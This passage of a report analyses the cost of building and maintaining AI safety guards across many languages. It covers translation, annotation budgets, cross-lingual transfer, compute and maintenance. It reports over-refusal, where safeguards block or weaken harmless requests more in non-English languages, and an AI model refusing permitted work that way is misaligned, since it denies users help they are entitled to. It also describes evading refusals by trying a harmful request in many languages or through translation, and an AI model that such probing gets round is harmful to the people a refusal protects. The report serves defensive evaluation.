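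The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests a simple check. A developer can take a request that a local rule blocks, change only the country or leader, and see whether the system still refuses. If it will draft a petition against one government but not a second, the rule probably protects the second government rather than the public. The check has exceptions, since a rumour that is harmless in one country could start a riot in another. People from the affected groups, as well as officials, should therefore review the results.

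Developers can also keep local additions as written rules that a guard receives with each message, instead of training them into its weights. People can then inspect, challenge and remove the rules. This approach is currently limited, because guards in the UbuntuGuard results applied such rules much less accurately in African languages than in English.

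## What each added language costs to build and maintain

To protect another language, a developer pays for translation, labelling and training before release, then for retesting, tracking new slang, handling appeals and monitoring for as long as the service runs. Each request also adds computing costs and processing time, and both are higher in languages that need more tokens for the same text.

### Translating and reviewing the data

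Machine translation is now the cheapest part of adding a language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* projects the cost of translating 2,113 test items into 11 languages. GPT-5-mini would cost about $97, or $9 per language, and GPT-5.1 about $145. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would cost $5, but 16% of its translations failed basic format checks in a trial in Thai, compared with 3% for GPT-5-mini.

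These projections come from only 14 items in Thai, and they leave out repairs. In the two parts of the collection with repair records, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first. One more pass with GPT-4o fixed 392 of them, and later passes fixed all but four of the rest. Some translations passed the format checks even though they were still in English.

Human review costs far more than generating text with a model. *InstructLR* (2025) puts the cost of generating 50,000 pairs of instructions and replies in a low-resource language at $45 with a Gemini model. Having people review every pair, at $0.40 each, would cost $20,000. The paper proposes an automatic filter that leaves only 6,000 pairs for people to review, which cuts the review cost to $2,400. However, the reviewers never see the errors that the filter misses.

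Annotator pay varies widely. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers $0.50 per prompt to correct translations and adapt them to local settings. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) and *SEA-Guard* (2026) report rates of $18 an hour for student annotators working in Southeast Asian languages. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, reports daily rates of about $4.40 in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10 to $14 in Kenya. Eight hours at $18 would come to $144, or 10 to 33 times the *GENDIS* daily rates.

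Annotation can be fairly quick. Annotators in *SAGE* (2026), a translation project, got through about 100 Bengali sentence pairs an hour, so 2,000 pairs took 20 hours. Safety prompts are likely to take longer. Azime and colleagues gave annotators extra time and optional breaks because the material was disturbing. Their ten-language project needed 45 people, including one coordinator per language and 30 annotators. Each language needs a coordinator however few prompts it has, so small datasets cost more per prompt.

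Training time depends heavily on how much data the developer uses. In the *SAGE* project, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on all the available data took about 55 hours on eight chips. Fine-tuning on only the most useful data took 2.7 hours and produced a model that translated better.

### Training in 13 languages to cover 100

A developer can avoid most of the labelling by training a guard in a few languages and relying on cross-lingual transfer for the rest. *CREST*, from December 2025, describes a guard built this way on XLM-R, an encoder pre-trained on 100 languages. The method works as follows:

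1. Translate the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. Run each translation through XLM-R and average the vectors for its tokens, which gives one vector, e, per prompt.
3. Average these vectors over the N prompts in each language: μ = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N. Each language is now a single point.
4. Group the 100 points into eight clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together.
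5. Choose one to three languages with good translation and data from each cluster, for a total of 13.
6. Translate Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with 30,000 training examples, into the other 12 languages, and fine-tune XLM-R on all 13 to label prompts safe or unsafe.
7. Use the resulting guard in all 100 languages.

The 13 languages are English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. The paper calls them all high-resource, although Tamil and Swahili are low-resource by web share. Hindi and Tamil represent a cluster that includes Assamese and Sindhi, and Swahili represents one that includes Hausa and Amharic. Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu are not in any cluster because XLM-R's pre-training did not cover them.

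The paper's reason for using eight clusters is unclear. It says that eight maximises inertia, the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. But k-means is designed to minimise inertia, which is largest with only one cluster.

To test transfer, the developers compared guards trained directly on a low-resource language with one trained only on Hindi.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on Hindi |
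|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 84.65 | 83.91 |
| Sindhi | 85.59 | 86.11 |

These F1 scores suggest that training data in Assamese or Sindhi adds almost nothing once a guard has been trained on Hindi. However, they are averages over six translated benchmarks, four of which contain only harmful prompts. If half the prompts in the other two were harmful, a guard that flagged every prompt would average about 89, higher than any of these scores.

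Another experiment shows how this can mislead. The developers trained guards on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested them on six languages from each of the two clusters. The table gives average F1 scores separately for the four harmful-only benchmarks and the two mixed ones.

| Training data | Indic languages, harmful only | Indic languages, mixed | East and Southeast Asian languages, harmful only | East and Southeast Asian languages, mixed |
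|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 91.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| Chinese | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Both | 93.8 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

The guard trained on both languages had the highest overall average, from which the paper concludes that the two languages complement each other. But that guard's scores rose only on the harmful-only benchmarks and fell on the mixed ones, probably because it had become more likely to flag prompts of every kind. Training on a language from the right cluster raised scores on the mixed benchmarks by only about one point.

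On XSTest, an English benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, the larger CREST model had an F1 of 69.83. Flagging all 450 prompts as harmful would score 61.5. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set of prompts about local cultures, the larger model scored 56.79 and the smaller one 69.42. The developers marked every prompt in this set as harmful, so the larger model's score means it missed about 60% of them. The machine-translated tests are therefore a poor guide to how CREST handles local harms, although the larger model did better on IndicSafe, a set of prompts in South Asian languages, where it scored 81.8.

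### A labelling budget

At AfriGuard's scale of about 2,000 prompts, with three labels from native speakers for each, a language needs about 6,000 labels. The table assumes 100 languages and $0.50 per label. That price may be too high, because Akinode and colleagues paid it per prompt for slower work. At $18 an hour and 100 labels an hour, each label would cost $0.18.

| Plan | Labels | Cost at $0.50 |
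|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts in each of 100 languages | 600,000 | $300,000 |
| 2,000 prompts in each of 13 languages | 78,000 | $39,000 |
| 64 prompts in each of 100 languages | 19,200 | $9,600 |

Labelling data in only 13 of the 100 languages cuts the labelling cost by 87%, but leaves the other 87 languages without a test labelled by native speakers. A developer would not know, for example, whether protection had transferred to Hausa, how many harmless Hausa requests the guard blocked, or whether it recognised harms specific to northern Nigeria. The developer could partly answer the first two questions with translated tests, but not the third.

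The 64 prompts, half of them harmful, are enough to set a threshold for Aziz and colleagues' repair but too few to test the result. If a system really refuses 80% of harmful requests, the rate measured on 32 prompts could easily fall anywhere from 66% to 94% by chance. So small a sample would also include few dialects or types of harm. A developer would need separate prompts for the test anyway, because a threshold usually performs better on the prompts used to choose it than on new ones.

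A compromise is to label the full set in 13 languages and only 464 prompts (64 for calibration and 400 for testing) in each of the other 87. Half of the test prompts would be harmful, giving the 200 of each kind needed to detect a 10-point difference, according to Sabadin and colleagues' calculations. This plan needs 78,000 + 87 × 464 × 3 = 199,104 labels, about a third of the full budget.

Using one label per prompt instead of three would cut labeling costs by two-thirds under any plan. This would do little damage on clear-cut prompts like AfriGuard's but is riskier for harder material. Native speakers agreed only 81.6% of the time with the labels in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark built from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings.

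### Why adding languages can weaken a model

Even if data were free, a developer could not keep adding languages to the same model without limit, because all the languages share the model's parameters. Training on one language can change parameters used for another, and if the total amount of training stays the same, each language gets less of it. Researchers call the resulting decline in performance the "curse of multilinguality".

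Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this in 774 training runs, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. They modelled a language's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, as

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and the other symbols are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11, so adding languages raises the loss unless the model grows. But ψ was −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

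To support four times as many languages without losing performance in any of them, a developer would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. Training would take 1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8 times as much compute, so compute grows almost in proportion to the number of languages. These results are for text prediction in pre-training and may not apply exactly to refusal.

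Extra data does not always make up for a model's fixed size. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that convert informal spelling to standard. On average, a language did best when the model covered two or three languages in total. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40%, even though the total training data had grown.

A larger model can make up for the performance lost when languages are added. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered scores in the original four, even though the amount of data for each stayed the same. New languages in a familiar script lowered scores as much as those in a new script. However, a larger model scored higher than all the smaller ones.

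The decline may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that a model's representation space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then require the same extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The proof concerns what a model could represent, and the paper also found that real models still get worse as languages are added.

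Doubling the number of parameters in CREST raised its average F1 more in Hausa (from 79.1 to 83.9) and Thai (from 77.7 to 84.7) than in English (from 83.7 to 86.3), which fits the idea that capacity matters. These averages include benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, so part of the gain could come from flagging more prompts.

### What each request costs

Zhao and colleagues also built two guards, called BabelGuard, and timed them against other guards on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. The table gives the average time per text, and the average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks.

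| Guard | Parameters | Seconds per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard | 1.5 billion | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.053 | 0.43 |
| BabelGuard, small | 1.5 billion | 0.055 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.111 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 0.225 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.330 | 0.69 |
| BabelGuard, large | 7 billion | 1.460 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 13.263 | 0.71 |

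Checking a million requests one at a time would take about 15 hours of chip time with the small BabelGuard, 406 hours with the large one and 3,684 hours with gpt-oss-safeguard. A real service would use less chip time per request by checking many at once. Even so, gpt-oss-safeguard's 13-second wait before every reply would be unacceptable in most chatbots.

Size explains only part of the difference in speed, since the smallest Qwen3Guard took twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. The length of the verdict also matters. The small BabelGuard writes only "safe" or "unsafe", while the large one also names the rule a text breaks and explains why. A developer could use the small guard on live requests and the large one for appeals, where the explanation is more useful and a delay matters less.

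BabelGuard's F1 scores may be inflated, because part of its training data came from the same collections as two of the six benchmarks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the guards only on their own data, the averages fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Their own benchmark also covers mostly well-resourced languages, such as French and Japanese, so the large guard's advantage may not hold for Amharic.

Requests in low-resource languages also tend to need more tokens than the same requests in English. Tokenisers usually learn from data with a lot of English, so they split words in other languages into smaller tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared 20 African languages with English on 11 tokenisers and found that every language needed more tokens than English on every tokeniser. A text of 100 tokens in English would need between 129 tokens, in Swahili, and 892, in N'Ko, a West African language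 with its own script.

Longer sequences make both the guard and the chatbot more expensive to run. They also fill the guard's input limit sooner, which for CREST is 512 tokens. If a language needed 8.92 times as many tokens as English, that limit would only fit a text that takes about 57 tokens in English. CREST's developers removed texts over the limit from their training and test data, but a working service would have to split them or leave part of each one unchecked.

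Users pay a cost as well, when safety training makes replies less helpful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this on harmless prompts that look sensitive. They compared four models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed, and asked a judge model which reply was more helpful. The cost in language L is

Cost(L) = P(the judge prefers the version without refusal training's effect).

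In most cases, the safeguards reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and many of these languages also gained less safety. On the hardest prompts, most of this loss came from outright refusals. On the other two test sets, the models usually answered but gave less practical or complete information, so a developer who counts only refusals would miss much of the loss. A small loss can also mean that the safeguards seldom took effect, as with Qwen3 in some languages.

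### Keeping protection up to date

Companies publish little about what they spend on maintaining protection in each language. The table uses invented but modest assumptions to estimate the native-speaker work needed each year.

| Task | Assumption | Labels per language | Labels for 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | Four model releases, 50 replies each, three labels per reply | 600 | 60,000 |
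| New slang and scams | 100 new prompts every three months, three labels each | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Monitoring | 100 real conversations a month, one label each | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 300,000 |

At this rate, two years of maintenance would need as many labels as building the full dataset for 100 languages. Training the guard in only 13 of these languages does not reduce maintenance, because the other 87 still need checking. The developer would need 78,000 labels to build the guard and almost four times as many each year to maintain it.

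Automatic judges can reduce the work, but they also cost money. Azime and colleagues tested only ten models' responses to harmful requests, partly because judging the replies was so expensive. They gave the paid models they tested as classifiers one version of the instructions instead of five. Retesting also has to include languages the developer did not mean to affect, since an update for Hausa can alter how the same model handles Amharic.

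The time needed to review appeals depends on the number of users. Suppose a service wrongly refuses 50,000 requests a month in one language and users appeal 1% of these refusals. A reviewer who handles 100 appeals an hour would finish the 500 appeals in five hours. A language with ten appeals a month would take a few minutes, but the developer would still have to find someone who can read it.

Developers can update a guard for a policy change without retraining it from the beginning. Zhao and colleagues left 10% of their safety rules out of the large BabelGuard's first round of training, then added them in a second round along with about five examples for each old rule. The guard then performed equally well on old and new rules. Supplying a new rule with each request takes even less work because it requires no retraining. For rules missing from the first round, this raised the average F1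 from 0.61 to 0.75, though the retrained guard did better. Neither test involved a completely new legal system, and both used rules written in languages that the model already handled well.

### Deciding where to spend

A developer with a limited budget could divide it equally among languages, or in proportion to each language's number of users or expected harm. Suppose the budget covers a total of 10,000 labels for three invented languages. Expected harm here is the number of users multiplied by the share of harmful requests the model answers, assuming users of each language make harmful requests equally often.

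| Language | Users | Harmful requests answered | Equal effort | By users | By expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 2% | 3,333 | 9,009 | 4,348 |
| B | 10 million | 20% | 3,333 | 901 | 4,348 |
| C | 1 million | 60% | 3,333 | 90 | 1,304 |

Equal effort gives every language a basic level of testing, which a developer needs to discover how weak language C is, but it spends as much on a million people as on 100 million. Dividing the money in proportion to users helps the most people directly, but it favours languages that are already well served. A language may have few users because the chatbot works badly in it, and this policy would then keep the number low.

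Expected harm is a better guide in principle, because it directs money to places where many people face a serious failure. But estimating it requires failure rates, which nobody knows before testing. A fuller estimate would also include the severity of each harm, the help that users lose to wrongful refusals, and how much a label is likely to improve the results.

The number of users is also a weak guide because people who don't speak language C can use a translation tool to write to a chatbot in it and translate the reply back, as the tests of GPT-4 in 2023 showed. If these outsiders sent as many harmful requests in language C as two million ordinary users would, language C's share of the budget under expected harm would rise from 1,304 labels to 3,103.

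Someone who can try a harmful request in many languages has many chances to get an answer. If a model answered the request 5% of the time in each of 20 languages, and its failures were independent, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. Real failures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

This objection is strongest for languages that a model handles well but in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. In a language it handles badly, its reply may be too garbled to help anyone, at least until the model improves. The objection also matters most for severe harms, such as help with a biological weapon, where one success could affect people everywhere. A scam written in Igbo mainly threatens people who read Igbo, so the number of speakers is still a reasonable guide to that harm.

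The two threats also need different tests. Outsiders are likely to send machine-translated requests, so machine-translated tests are realistic for them. At GPT-5-mini's price, translating about 2,000 prompts into 100 languages would cost roughly $900, or somewhat more where the text needs more tokens. A developer could therefore test severe harms in every language and allocate the much larger budget for native speakers according to expected harm.
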